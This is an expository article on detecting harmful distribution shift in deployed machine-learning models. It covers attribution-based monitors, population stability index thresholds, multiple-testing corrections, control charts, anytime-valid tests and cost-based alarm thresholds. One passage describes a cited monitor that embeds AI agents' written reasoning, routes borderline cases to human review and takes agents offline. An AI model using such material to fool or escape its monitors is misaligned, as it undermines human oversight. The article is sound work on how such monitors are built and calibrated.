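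A much simpler monitor, which counts positive decisions per group, should have caught this failure. False positives rose by 32.6 points in the protected group while accuracy fell by only 4.2, so the model must also have flagged many more of the people who did reoffend. If about half of the group reoffended, the share of the group flagged must have risen by about 28 percentage points. Counting decisions this way requires a record of each person's group, but no outcomes or attributions. The COMPAS result is therefore a good argument against relying on a short list of top features, but a weaker one against monitoring without outcomes in general.

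### Warnings that come before the failure

An alarm is more useful if it comes before errors rise. In *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, Szandala and Raczkowski (2026) conclude that this can happen only if the model has a fallback, a second pattern it can use when the first disappears.

For example, suppose a fraud model gives a payment a score of 1 if it shows pattern A, pattern B or both, and a score of 0 if it shows neither. At first, all fraudulent payments show both. Then criminals give up A, and later B. With a baseline of 0, the Shapley formula gives these attributions for a fraudulent payment:

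| Stage | Score | Attribution of A | Attribution of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud shows A and B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Fraud shows only B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud shows neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle stage the model still catches every fraud, so its accuracy and scores are unchanged. Its attributions have already changed, and the monitor's warning time is the time left until B disappears too. However, the monitor would have to measure importance on the right payments. If fraud makes up half a percent of payments and legitimate payments show neither pattern, A's average importance over all payments falls by only 0.0025. The change would be obvious among the highest-scoring payments.

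Szandala and Raczkowski tested this idea on graphs, which are networks of nodes joined by links. Their model had to recognise graphs that contained at least one of two tightly linked clusters, again called A and B. An attribution method gave each link a weight, and the monitor tracked how much weight remained on the kinds of link that had mattered most in the reference period. They defined failure using conformal prediction, which gives each case a set of possible labels and calibrates the sets so that at least 90% contain the true one. The model counted as failing when that share fell detectably below 90%.

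They wrote down their predictions for six kinds of change before running the experiment, and added a control to measure a blind spot they expected. Each ran with 30 random seeds for 130 steps. In the first four rows of the table, A erodes early and B erodes later.

| Change | Prediction | Median lead, in steps | Runs with a lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's links thin out | warning | 9 | 70% |
| A's nodes disappear | warning | 13 | 93% |
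| A's nodes disappear and harmless traffic grows | warning | 8 | 70% |
| A's links move to new nodes | warning | −14 | 7% |
| A and B collapse together | no lead | −1 | 3% |
| Harmless traffic grows | no alarm | no alarm in 30 runs | – |
| Background links multiply | no alarm, despite harm | no alarm in 30 runs | – |

Five of the six predictions held. The exception was the fourth row, where the alarm came 14 steps too late because the new links looked like the same kind as the old ones. The researchers then added a second statistic that tracks how the weight is distributed among the kinds of link. With both statistics, the median lead in that row became 8.5 steps. They designed this fix after seeing the failure, so it is weaker evidence than the rest. It also raised a false alarm in one of ten harmless runs not used for tuning.

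The most convincing evidence for the fallback explanation comes from differences between the models. Because of chance variation in training, 18 of the 30 models could still classify graphs with at least 96% accuracy after A was gone, and the other 12 could not. When A's nodes disappeared, these 18 models gave a median lead of 29 steps, and every run had a lead. The other 12 had a median lead of −3.5 steps across the gradual changes the researchers compared. The lead also tended to be longer when more time passed between the start of the drift and the failure (rank correlation 0.79 over 150 runs).

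The attribution method also affects how early a monitor reacts. In a smaller test, two methods that give each link a graded weight reacted before accuracy fell in all 10 runs. A third method, which checks whether deleting a link flips the prediction, reacted a median of 7 steps after accuracy had fallen. SHAP also gives graded attributions, so it may behave like the first two, but the test didn't include it.

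They then tested the monitor on Elliptic, a public graph of Bitcoin transactions, some of which are labelled as illicit. To create drift, they first removed the best-connected neighbours of each transaction, then gave illicit transactions features copied from legitimate ones. The monitor detected the drift in all 15 runs, and errors rose detectably in 14 of them. Its median lead over the rise in errors was 27 steps. It raised no false alarms in 15 runs without drift. Two other monitors, one comparing the structure of the graphs and the other comparing the model's internal representation of them, gave slightly longer leads of 32 and 30 steps, but raised false alarms in 2 and 3 of the 15 runs respectively.

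These results are encouraging, but the monitor's advantage over one with two false alarms could be luck. Even with no false alarms in 15 runs, the true rate could be as high as about 18% per run. A more serious limitation is that the harmful stage followed the loss of the first pattern in every test. No test let A disappear while B survived for good. In that case the monitor would presumably raise the same alarm, but no failure would follow. The experiments show that a shift in importance can come well before a failure, but not how often such a shift leads to one.

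### Failures without a warning

In the last row of the table, where background links multiplied, the 90% guarantee failed in all 30 runs and the importance monitor never raised an alarm. A and B were both intact, so the model kept giving weight to the same links. Szandala and Raczkowski had predicted this, and it resembles Taly and Sato's XOR example, in which the model does not use an input that has become decisive.

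Monitors of the graph itself caught this failure easily. One of them, which compares the distribution of the number of links per node, detected the growth of background links in all 30 runs with its threshold set high enough to avoid false alarms in the harmless runs. Under the same condition, its median lead across all the harmful runs was 8 steps, compared with 3 for the importance monitor. On the synthetic data, this input monitor therefore detected harm better than the importance monitor.

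The importance monitor's one clear advantage was that it raised no false alarms in the harmless runs when every monitor used the default threshold. The input monitor, which counts links, raised false alarms in 87% of those runs. An operator needs examples of harmless change to tune the input monitor for its best performance, and many won't have them.

Elliptic also contains a real failure, caused by the sudden shutdown of a darknet market. Neither the importance monitors nor a check on the share of transactions predicted to be illicit raised an alarm in any of 15 repetitions. After the shutdown, the prediction sets contained the correct label for only 8% of illicit transactions. The figure for all transactions rose to 93% because most transactions are legitimate, so anyone who watched only that figure would have thought the model had improved.

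In *Using explainable machine learning to characterise data drift*, Duckworth, Chmiel and colleagues (2021) took a model that predicts emergency admissions and tracked its SHAP values through the first wave of COVID-19 in 2020. This was one of the earlier attempts to monitor a model this way, and they also tried to use the changes in importance to identify new health risks. The model's AUC fell only slightly, although the mix of patients changed a great deal.

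One pandemic is too few events to estimate a detection rate or a false alarm rate. Everyone in the hospital also knew the pandemic had begun, so an alarm that something had changed would have added little. Knowing which features had changed could still have helped clinicians.

*Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* notes that admission models using only the information available at triage reach AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but that few researchers have studied how the models' inputs or performance change over time. The study simulates drift, which lets researchers vary its type and strength.

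### When importance adds to input monitoring

For a linear model with a fixed background, monitoring importance adds very little to monitoring the inputs, because each feature's attributions drift in proportion to the feature itself. A lender with a linear scorecard can multiply each input's drift by its weight and get the same information without SHAP. The first table supports this, since the simple input test matched the attributions on the logistic regression model.

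Monitoring importance is more useful when a model has many inputs and most of them drift. In Ozechi's fraud data, between 202 and 264 of the 376 features had shifted significantly in each window, too many to investigate one by one. Each window had 59,054 payments, and in samples that large even tiny shifts can be statistically significant, so many of them were probably too small to matter. Attributions in units of the score would let an engineer start with the features whose drift moves the score most.

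This makes importance better suited to finding the cause of a problem than to detecting it. *DriftGuard* (2026), a system for models that forecast supply-chain demand, compares SHAP attributions to find the source of a drift and choose a repair. The paper reports that this works better than relying on errors alone. Similarly, in the incident at Google, accuracy had dropped too, and the attributions mainly showed where to look.

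Diagnosis works better if the monitor distinguishes features that are missing more often from features that the model uses differently when they are present. Szandala and Raczkowski tested this by adding a decoy cluster that decayed on the same schedule as A but was unrelated to the label. When they ranked links by loss of raw importance, all the top links were decoys. After they divided each link's importance by how often the link was present, 62% of the top links were predictive of the label.

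On tabular data, the equivalent is to divide a feature's total attribution by the number of cases in which it has a value. An operator should also keep the total, because the missing values may themselves be the fault, as they were at Google. In the test where A's nodes disappeared, dividing by the current frequency cut the median lead from 13 steps to 6.5.

Monitoring importance adds most when a model can fall back on other features, because its scores can stay the same after it loses its first source of evidence. An input monitor can detect that loss, but it can't show whether the model was using the missing features. Owners can check for a fallback before deployment by replacing a group of related features with background values in held-out data and measuring the remaining accuracy. If accuracy hardly falls, a later drop in that group's importance may be an early warning, and there may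 be time to restore the data or retrain. If accuracy collapses, losing those features will do harm at once, so the owner needs an input monitor that reacts quickly. The check requires labelled data and a good guess about which features are likely to fail, so owners should start with features from suppliers or other teams' pipelines.

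## Why false alarms accumulate

An alarm is false when no harmful shift caused it. Either nothing changed and the statistic crossed its threshold by chance, or something changed but the model's errors did not rise. Reducing one kind of false alarm can increase the other.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) give a simple example of the second kind. A model sorts cases into two classes that are easy to tell apart, and the share of cases in one class falls from 70% to 30%. A test on the inputs should detect this shift, but the model still classifies nearly every case correctly. They therefore propose raising an alarm only when the error exceeds its original level by more than a tolerance set in advance. This test needs at least some true outcomes, though, so a lender would wait months for the result. Mougan Navarro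 warns that tests on single inputs don't measure performance, so their alarms can lead to needless retraining.

Some monitors compare a distance with a fixed threshold. Others use a significance test, which at the 5% level raises an alarm in 5% of windows when nothing has changed. The usual remedies affect the two kinds of false alarm differently:

| Remedy | Alarms with no change | Alarms about harmless changes |
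|---|---|---|
| Stricter significance level | fewer | little effect if windows are large |
| Larger windows, fixed distance threshold | fewer | changes above the threshold still raise alarms |
| Larger windows, significance test | same rate | more |
| Ignoring changes below a minimum size | fewer | fewer, but large harmless changes remain |
| Testing for a rise in error | limited by the test's own error rate | few |

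### Repeated tests

A monitor that runs one test a day at the 5% level raises about 18 alarms a year even when nothing is wrong (365 × 0.05). If the tests are independent, the chance of a year without any alarms is less than one in 100 million. In *When Your Model Stops Working*, Farran (2026) makes the same point about daily checks of a model's calibration (whether its predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur).

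Testing more features makes a false alarm more likely. With 20 independent features, each tested at 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 5%/20 = 0.25%.

| Tests each day | Level per test | Chance of an alarm each day | Days with an alarm per year |
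|---|---|---|---|
| 1 feature | 5% | 5% | 18 |
| 20 features | 5% | 64% | 234 |
| 20 features, corrected for features | 0.25% | 4.9% | 18 |
| 20 features, corrected for features and days | 0.014% | 0.27% | 1 |

Applying a Bonferroni correction across features only brings the owner back to 18 false alarms a year, because it corrects for the 20 tests within a day but not for the 365 days of testing. For one false alarm a year, each test needs a significance level of about one in 7,300.

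Real features are usually correlated, so their alarms tend to occur together. If all 20 were perfectly correlated, an uncorrected monitor would raise alarms on only 5% of days, but would flag all 20 features each time. The Bonferroni correction would keep the false alarm rate below its limit, but it would be much stricter than necessary, allowing about one alarm a year instead of 18.

Software often offers a second correction, based on the false discovery rate. DataEval's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov* explains that Bonferroni controls the probability of at least one false positive, while the false discovery rate correction allows an expected fraction of false positives. The second correction helps when some features have changed and the owner wants to know which ones. When nothing has changed, every flagged feature is a false discovery, so a 5% limit still allows alarms on about 5% of days.

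One can also correct for repeated testing by splitting a total error budget among all future tests. Podkopaev and Ramdas consider two ways to do this. If the total budget is 10% and each test gets half as much as the one before, the 30th test has a significance level of about one in 11 billion. If each test's share is instead proportional to one over the square of its number, the 30th test's level is about one in 15,000. Either way, later tests need ever stronger evidence to raise an alarm. In their simulations, even the second option gave looser bounds than a sequential test, a method designed for continuous checking.

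They also simulated what happens without any correction. They generated streams of coin flips that came up heads 60% of the time and computed a lower bound on that rate, using a standard formula meant to be wrong at most 10% of the time. The error rate stayed within 10% when they checked once, at a sample size fixed in advance. When they recomputed the bound as flips came in, the share of streams in which it had been wrong at some point quickly passed 10%.

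### Small windows and the stability index

A fixed distance threshold avoids significance levels, but its false alarm rate depends on the window size. One example is the population stability index (PSI). By convention, a PSI below 0.1 means no real change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a moderate change, and anything higher means a major one. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023) trace these limits to a 1994 book on credit scoring by E. M. Lewis in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*. Yurdakul (2018) points out in a doctoral dissertation, *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, that people use them without reference to error rates.

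Yurdakul and Naranjo went on to show that a rescaled PSI approximately follows a chi-squared distribution when nothing has changed, as du Pisanie, Allison and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures*, report. If the reference data are very large, the window has n cases and the histogram has B bins, then

n × PSI ≈ chi-squared with B − 1 degrees of freedom

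A chi-squared variable's average equals its degrees of freedom, so with ten bins the PSI averages 9/n. Adding up the bins gives the same result. For small deviations, each bin contributes about (q − p)²/p to the PSI, where p is its reference share and q its share in the window. Under random sampling, (q − p)² averages p(1 − p)/n, so the contribution averages (1 − p)/n. For ten equal bins and a window of 100, that is 0.009 per bin and 0.09 in total. Deviations in either direction add to the PSI, so the noise never cancels out.

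When nothing is wrong, the average value for a window of 100 is therefore 0.09, just below the first customary limit of 0.1, and about 35% of values exceed that limit. The last column of the table shows results from Potgieter and colleagues' simulations, which used a million datasets per setting.

| Window size | Average PSI | Chance above 0.1 | Chance above 0.25 | Chance above 0.25, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
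| 50 | 0.18 | 83% | 19% | 24% |
| 100 | 0.09 | 35% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 0.045 | 1.8% | near 0 | near 0 |
| 500 | 0.018 | near 0 | near 0 | near 0 |

The approximation is too optimistic for small windows, especially far out in the tail. If the reference is only as large as the window, as when a monitor compares today with yesterday, sampling noise in the reference doubles the average PSI, and the PSI for a window of 100 exceeds 0.1 about 83% of the time. Using fewer bins reduces false alarms. With five bins and a large reference, the PSI for a window of 100 exceeds 0.1 only 4% of the time.

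Potgieter and colleagues also criticise the fixed limits for missing changes in large windows. When they simulated a shift with a true PSI of 0.1 in ten bins, the measured PSI exceeded 0.25 in 55% of windows of 50 observations but in only 0.03% of windows of 500. This seems less of a fault than they suggest, because the larger windows measure the shift accurately and a limit of 0.25 is not meant to flag a shift of 0.1. The small windows raised more alarms because noise made the shift look bigger than it was.

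Google's measure, the difference in average absolute attribution, depends on window size in the same way. If income's absolute attribution has a standard deviation of 2 points across cases, its average over 100 cases has a standard error of 0.2 points. A threshold of 0.3 points would then raise an alarm in about 13% of windows with no change, but in almost none if each window had 1,000 cases.

### Thirty days without drift

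Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, measured how often common monitors raise alarms when nothing has changed. The experiment used the 14 features of the Adult Income dataset and drew a random batch of records from the reference distribution for each of 30 simulated days. The PSI monitor used ten bins and raised an alarm if any feature's PSI exceeded 0.2. The table's second column gives averages over five runs, and the third gives the number the chi-squared approximation predicts for 14 independent features.

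| Window size | Days with a false alarm, out of 30 | Predicted days |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 29.9 |
| 100 | 29 | 6.7 |
| 150 | 12.2 | 0.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 | near 0 |

The false alarms stopped at 300 cases. A lender with 50 applications a day would have to combine six days of applications to reach that number.

Above 50 cases, the PSI did far worse than the theory predicts. Nearly empty bins may explain much of this. Some of the dataset's features, such as capital gains, are zero for most people, so they can't be divided into ten bins of equal size. If a bin holds 2% of the reference data, a window of 100 cases will contain none from that bin 13% of the time. If the software then substitutes a share of 0.01%, that bin alone adds about 0.1 to the PSI. Attributions can have the same problem, since a feature may contribute almost nothing to most decisions. Operators should therefore not rely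 on the chi-squared formula for such features. They can instead draw many windows from reference data and count the alarms.

Singh also evaluated significance tests, including the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, with and without a Bonferroni correction. The paper's tables don't support Singh's claims that the correction substantially reduced false alarms and made the tests miss more real changes. The corrected and uncorrected counts are identical for every test at every window size, and the table of detection rates covers only the standard settings. Singh also gives the corrected significance level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036.

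The supposedly uncorrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised alarms on at most 0.4 of the 30 days. Testing 14 independent features at the 5% level would raise alarms on about 15 days without a Bonferroni correction, or 1.5 with it. The software may have corrected both versions of the test. Singh used alibi-detect, among other libraries, and its Kolmogorov–Smirnov detector applies Bonferroni by default, according to Seldon's *alibi_detect.cd.ks*. The low counts are therefore weak evidence that uncorrected tests are safe.

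### Large windows and trivial changes

Large windows cause the opposite problem for significance tests, which can then flag very small changes. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a bank whose customers were 50% men when it developed its model and are 50.5% men now. With 100,000 customers, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so it would reject stability even at the 1% level. The PSI for this change is about 0.0001, a thousandth of the first customary limit.

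A Bonferroni correction does not prevent alarms about small but real changes, because enough data will make any real change significant at any level. *Assessing the representativeness of large medical data using population stability index* (Lu, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared US cancer patients across years, with roughly 240,000 to 310,000 patients per year. Most chi-squared tests were significant even after a Bonferroni correction, although every significant difference was small by a standard measure of effect size.

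Lu and colleagues recommend the PSI instead, partly because it indicated a major change in patients' ages between 2000 and 2016, with a value of 2.96. But they entered percentages into a formula that requires proportions, which made the result 100 times too large. The correct value is about 0.03, which counts as no real change under the customary limits. A monitor with the same mistake would raise alarms constantly, and no statistical correction would fix the problem.

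A better approach is to set a tolerable size of change, as Nigenda and colleagues do with their distance ε. Potgieter and colleagues test whether the share of cases in any category has moved by more than a tolerance δ, but they recommend shrinking δ as the sample grows, so very small changes in large samples can again trigger alarms. In one portfolio of 10,000 borrowers, their method returned its most severe result, a recommendation that the bank rebuild the model, at a PSI of only 0.0045. A tolerance based on how the change would affect decisions, such as 5 percentage points in any category, would avoid this problem.

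Even a large change can be harmless. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, trained a model on hospital data from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, then applied it to data from each later half-year. The model's performance fell little or not at all, but general shift detectors raised more alarms than the researchers' own method, which was designed to ignore harmless changes. Their method samples alternative models that also fit the training data and raises an alarm when one of them disagrees with the deployed model unusually often. This targets changes that affect predictions, but it can be unreliable with little data. In a test on heart disease with 50 cases per window, the method detected harmful shifts 69% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points between runs.

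### When harm is rare

Even a fairly accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful shifts are rare. Suppose 1 window in 200 contains a harmful shift, which is about two days a year for a daily monitor. The table compares two threshold settings over 2,000 windows, 10 of which contain a harmful shift.

| | Sensitive setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful windows detected | 90% | 70% |
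| False alarm rate in other windows | 5% | 0.5% |
| Harmful windows detected | 9 | 7 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 8% | 41% |

Only 8% of alarms are real under the sensitive setting. Raising its detection rate to 100% would increase that share only to 9%, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. The strict setting misses two more harmful windows but avoids about 90 false alarms, which reduces the risk of alert fatigue.

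The extra misses may matter less than they seem to. Many faults last for days, so a monitor that misses one on Monday may catch it on Tuesday. If each day gave an independent 70% chance of detection, the strict setting would catch 97% of faults within three days. In practice the days are not independent, because a fault too small to detect on Monday will probably still be too small on Tuesday.

The 0.5% false alarm rate has to include alarms caused by harmless changes as well as those caused by chance. Suppose chance causes alarms in 0.5% of windows, but 5% of the windows without harm contain a real but harmless change, which the monitor detects 70% of the time. The 2,000 windows then produce about 79 false alarms instead of 10, and the share of alarms that indicate harm falls from 41% back to 8%.

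## Methods for setting the alarm threshold

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but lets larger faults go unnoticed. The best threshold depends on the model, the window size and how much harm false alarms and missed faults each do, yet monitoring software usually comes with a default.

### Default thresholds

By default, Google Cloud monitors every feature with a threshold of 0.3. Its documentation defines this as a limit on the distance between input distributions, which Google measures on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences in attributions are in units of the model's score, so 0.3 can be far too high or far too low. In a model that outputs probabilities, a feature might move the average score by 0.05. If a fault removed that feature, its importance would fall by only 0.05, which would never trigger the alarm. On a credit scale with hundreds of points, 0.3 may be no larger than normal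 daily variation.

Two pieces of sample code that AWS offers to replace its own monitoring product have very different default thresholds. A pipeline for batch predictions sends an alert when more than 30% of the input features drift. A lighter sample for live predictions sends one when more than 5% drift, or when any feature the owner has listed as critical drifts. For a model with 20 features, the 30% rule requires seven drifting features and the 5% rule requires two. If each feature independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm each day, the 5% rule raises a false alarm on 26% of days and the 30% rule about once in 80 years. But the 30% rule would miss most faults like the one at Google, where a single feature lost coverage. The list of critical features is a better idea, because the owner has to think about which ones matter.

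AWS also sets default minimums for performance, including an accuracy of 0.80 and an AUC of 0.75. The Lending Club model in *CredWise* had an AUC of 0.71, so it would have been below the minimum from the start. A fraud model that labeled every payment legitimate would easily pass the accuracy minimum because fraud is rare.

Farran tested seven drift detectors from a popular software library at their default settings. Each ran on 10,000 simulated data streams in which nothing changed for the first 2,500 observations. Four detectors raised a false alarm during that period in more than 90% of the streams, while another, ADWIN, did so in only 0.9%. Default settings can evidently work well, but an owner has to test them to know whether they do.

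### Resampling the reference data

The most direct method is to measure how much the statistic varies when nothing has changed:

1. Choose an acceptable false alarm rate per window, α.
2. From the reference attributions, draw one random sample as large as the reference data and another as large as a live window, both with replacement.
3. Compute the monitor statistic between the two samples.
4. Repeat many times, and set the threshold at the value that only a share α of the results exceed.

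The sample sizes in step 2 must match those used in live monitoring. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) describes a monitor for AI agents that turns each agent's written reasoning into a vector of 128 numbers, then compares the average vector from 500 validation runs with that from the latest 100 live runs. A common shortcut for setting the threshold is to split the validation runs into two halves of 250 and compare their averages. But an average over 250 runs is less noisy than one over 100, so the threshold comes out too low. In the paper's simulation, a threshold meant to flag 5% of unchanged agents in the highest risk tier flagged about 90%. Drawing samples of 500 and 100 instead removed the problem.

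The variance of the difference between two averages is proportional to 1/N + 1/n, where N and n are the sample sizes. This sum is 0.008 for two halves of 250 and 0.012 for samples of 500 and 100. That gap is enough to raise the false alarm rate from 5% to 90% because the statistic adds up noise from 128 dimensions and so barely varies from window to window. The half-split sets the threshold at about 1.2 times the statistic's average between halves, while the average for real windows is 1.5 times as high as that between halves. For the importance of a single feature, the same mistake would raise the false alarm rate only to 11%. The effect is much worse when the reference is far larger than the window, as it often is in practice. With 50,000 reference cases and windows of 500, a half-split would give a false alarm rate of about 70% even for a single feature.

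For a model with many features, the owner can draw whole rows of attributions, divide each feature's change by its usual variation, and record only the largest result in each draw. A single threshold on that maximum then covers all the features and accounts for their correlations, which a Bonferroni correction ignores. One false alarm a year from daily windows requires an α of 1/365. Only about three of 1,000 draws would exceed that threshold, so 10,000 or more draws are better. These take little computation because the attributions already exist.

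Resampling assumes that live cases vary like randomly drawn reference cases. Real data often include busy weeks, marketing campaigns and slow trends, and Narayanan and Nagaraj acknowledge that their thresholds can then be too optimistic. Drawing whole days or weeks instead of single cases preserves some of this variation. An owner with a year of quiet daily records can also check how many of those days would have raised an alarm.

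### Control charts

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to decide when a machine needs attention. The original kind, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a measurement is more than three standard deviations from its average. For normally distributed measurements, this happens by chance 0.27% of the time. SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* calculates the expected number of windows before a false alarm, called the average run length, as 1/0.0027, or about 370.

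With limits at three standard deviations, one feature checked daily produces about one false alarm a year, and 20 independent features produce one every 19 days. Widening the limits to 3.8 standard deviations brings the total for the 20 features back to about one a year. These are averages, and individual runs vary widely. Even a single feature with three-standard-deviation limits has a 10% chance of a false alarm within the first 39 days.

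A Shewhart chart judges each window alone, so it is slow to detect a small change that persists. Two other charts accumulate evidence. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit to Roberts in 1959, is

zₜ = r·xₜ + (1 − r)·zₜ₋₁

where xₜ is the feature's importance in window t and r is the weight on the newest window. According to SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, the limits settle at the average plus or minus kσ√(r/(n(2 − r))), where σ is the standard deviation of one case, n is the number of cases per window and k is usually about 3. With r = 0.2, the limits are a third as wide as on a Shewhart chart.

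The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead adds up deviations:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + dₜ − k)

Here dₜ is the number of standard deviations by which the window exceeds the average, and k is an allowance, often 0.5, that stops small deviations from adding up. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h, and a second sum tracks decreases. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, the average run length is again about 370. The table gives the average number of windows between a lasting change and the alarm.

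| Change, in standard deviations | Shewhart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
| None | 370 | 370 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 35 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

An EWMA with r = 0.2 performs much like the CUSUM. Both suit pipeline faults that last for weeks, while the Shewhart chart detects large faults slightly faster.

SAS notes that several authors assumed independent, identically distributed data when they calculated average run lengths for the EWMA. Importance on consecutive days is often correlated. If that correlation is 0.5 and fades as the days get further apart, the standard deviation of an EWMA with r = 0.2 is about 1.5 times what the formula assumes, so the EWMA would be outside its three-sigma limits 5% of the time instead of 0.27%. The standard deviation of importance between windows should come from past windows, because a formula based on random sampling leaves out ordinary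 differences between days.

### Tests that allow continuous checking

A control chart raises a false alarm sooner or later. Anytime-valid tests instead limit the probability of *ever* raising one, however long the monitor runs. Farran's version of such a test can be applied to an importance statistic as follows:

1. Find the rank Rₜ of the newest window's statistic among all t windows so far.
2. Convert it to a p-value, pₜ = (Rₜ − 1 + Vₜ)/t, where Vₜ is a random number between 0 and 1. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so pₜ is uniform between 0 and 1.
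3. Bet against uniformity. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into B equal bins, and before seeing pₜ, spread a stake over them in proportion to how many earlier p-values fell in each. Every count starts at 1. The payoff eₜ is B times the share of the stake on the bin where pₜ lands.
4. Update the accumulated wealth, starting from M₀ = 0: Mₜ = eₜ × (Mₜ₋₁ + wₜ), where wₜ = 1/(t(t + 1)).
5. Raise an alarm when Mₜ reaches 1/α.

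Suppose there are four bins with counts of 1, 1, 1 and 5. If the next p-value lands in the last bin, the payoff is 4 × 5/8 = 2.5. Otherwise, it is 0.5. When nothing has changed, each bin has a 25% chance, so the average payoff is 1 and the bet is fair. After a change, the p-values tend to gather in a few bins, and the wealth grows.

The weights wₜ are needed because the date of the change is unknown. They add up to 1 and set how much of the betting money enters at each window, with half at the first, a sixth at the second, a twelfth at the third and so on. Every window therefore has some new money to bet on a change that starts there.

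The guarantee comes from Ville's inequality, which states that in a fair game starting with a wealth of 1,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

With α = 5%, the limit is 20. If a gambler who stops at 20 had more than a 5% chance of getting there, their expected wealth would exceed the starting wealth of 1, and the game would not be fair.

Farran's own monitor needs true outcomes, because it ranks each outcome within the model's predicted distribution. In the simulated streams, it raised false alarms in 3.8% of cases, within its 5% limit, and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change and 189 for a gradual one, but 1,919 for a change that began in a small part of the data and spread. ADWIN was faster in all three scenarios and had fewer false alarms, although it has no guarantee over an unlimited period.

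Ranks don't reflect how large a change is, so this test is slow with daily windows. Suppose a fault after 100 quiet days pushes every new value of the statistic above all the old ones. With four bins, the wealth would still take nearly four weeks to reach 20. The delay grows with the length of the quiet period because the bets follow the old pattern, and the faulty windows gradually look normal as they fill the top ranks. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the counts periodically.

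Autocorrelation is a bigger problem because the ranks are uniform only if every ordering of the windows is equally likely. When importance changes slowly over several months, high ranks tend to follow high ranks, the bets profit from the pattern, and the 5% limit no longer holds. One remedy is to forecast each window's importance from the season and recent values, then test the forecast errors.

Some drift is expected and harmless, and a test can allow for it. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) does this by weighting earlier cases when computing the p-value. If the people in the data get younger, earlier young cases count for more, so the p-values stay roughly uniform as long as the outcomes for people of a given age haven't changed. A separate test on the inputs determines when the weighting starts. If both tests raise alarms, the inputs have probably shifted too far for the weights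 to correct. If only the main test does, concept drift is more likely.

On a medical spending dataset, Prinster and colleagues created a shift that left the model's prediction intervals as reliable as before. Only the unweighted test raised unnecessary alarms. For harmful concept drift in three datasets, the weighted test took 116 to 190 observations on average to raise an alarm, compared with 537 to 803 for a sequential test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. A variant that guarantees a minimum average run length, instead of limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm, took 102 to 156. Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory by adding the condition that a new case may depend on which values came before it but not on their order. Autocorrelated data violate that condition.

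The main test in *WATCH* uses outcomes and needs some care when adapted to attributions. If the model and background are fixed, weights that fully corrected for the change in inputs would hide every change in the attributions, including one caused by a broken pipeline. The owner should therefore weight only on variables whose drift is known to be harmless, such as the mix of regions.

### Weighing the costs

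None of these methods says how many false alarms are acceptable. That depends on what the mistakes cost. Let p be the probability that a window contains a harmful shift. Ignoring the window has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false. The alarm is cheaper when

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a needless investigation costs 2,000 and a missed fault costs 100,000, an alarm is worth raising when the probability of a fault exceeds 2,000/102,000, or about 2%. An alarm with a 97% chance of being false would still be worth raising, because the remaining 3% chance of a fault is above that limit.

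To apply this, the owner must convert the monitor statistic into a probability that the window contains a harmful shift. If 1 window in 200 contains one, the prior odds are 1 to 199. An alarm is worthwhile once the odds reach 2,000 to 100,000, or 1 to 50, so the observed value must be about four times as likely under a harmful shift as without one (199/50). Estimating that ratio requires past incidents or simulated faults, and few owners have many past incidents.

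The cost of missing a fault is easy to overstate. If a fault causes a loss of 100,000 over 20 days, missing it today and catching it tomorrow costs only about 5,000. Using 5,000 instead of 100,000 raises the limit from 2% to 29%.

The right threshold also depends on the response. If suspending a sound model costs 50,000, suspension makes sense only above a probability of 33%, while checking the data is worthwhile at 2%. Narayanan and Nagaraj use two levels. A result between 1 and 1.5 times the threshold goes to a human reviewer, and anything higher takes the agent offline. But they don't derive the factor of 1.5 from costs. They also allow false alarm rates of 5% for high-risk agents, 1% for medium-risk ones and 10% for low-risk ones, and it is hard to see what costs would justify the strictest limit for medium-risk agents.

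### Testing for harm instead of change

The alternative is to set the threshold on the model's error, as in the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas. The test raises an alarm when a lower bound on the error since deployment exceeds an upper bound on the original error by more than a set tolerance. The bounds remain valid when checked continuously, even if the data keep drifting.

If the data keep drifting, however, the method tracks the average error since monitoring began, which can hide a late fault. Suppose a model has a 10% error rate for 400 days, then 20%, and the tolerance is 5 percentage points. The average passes 15% only after another 400 days. Starting a new test every day solves this but weakens the guarantee. If each test has a false alarm probability of δ, the procedure's average run length is only guaranteed to be at least 1/δ, which is 20 windows for tests at the 5% level.

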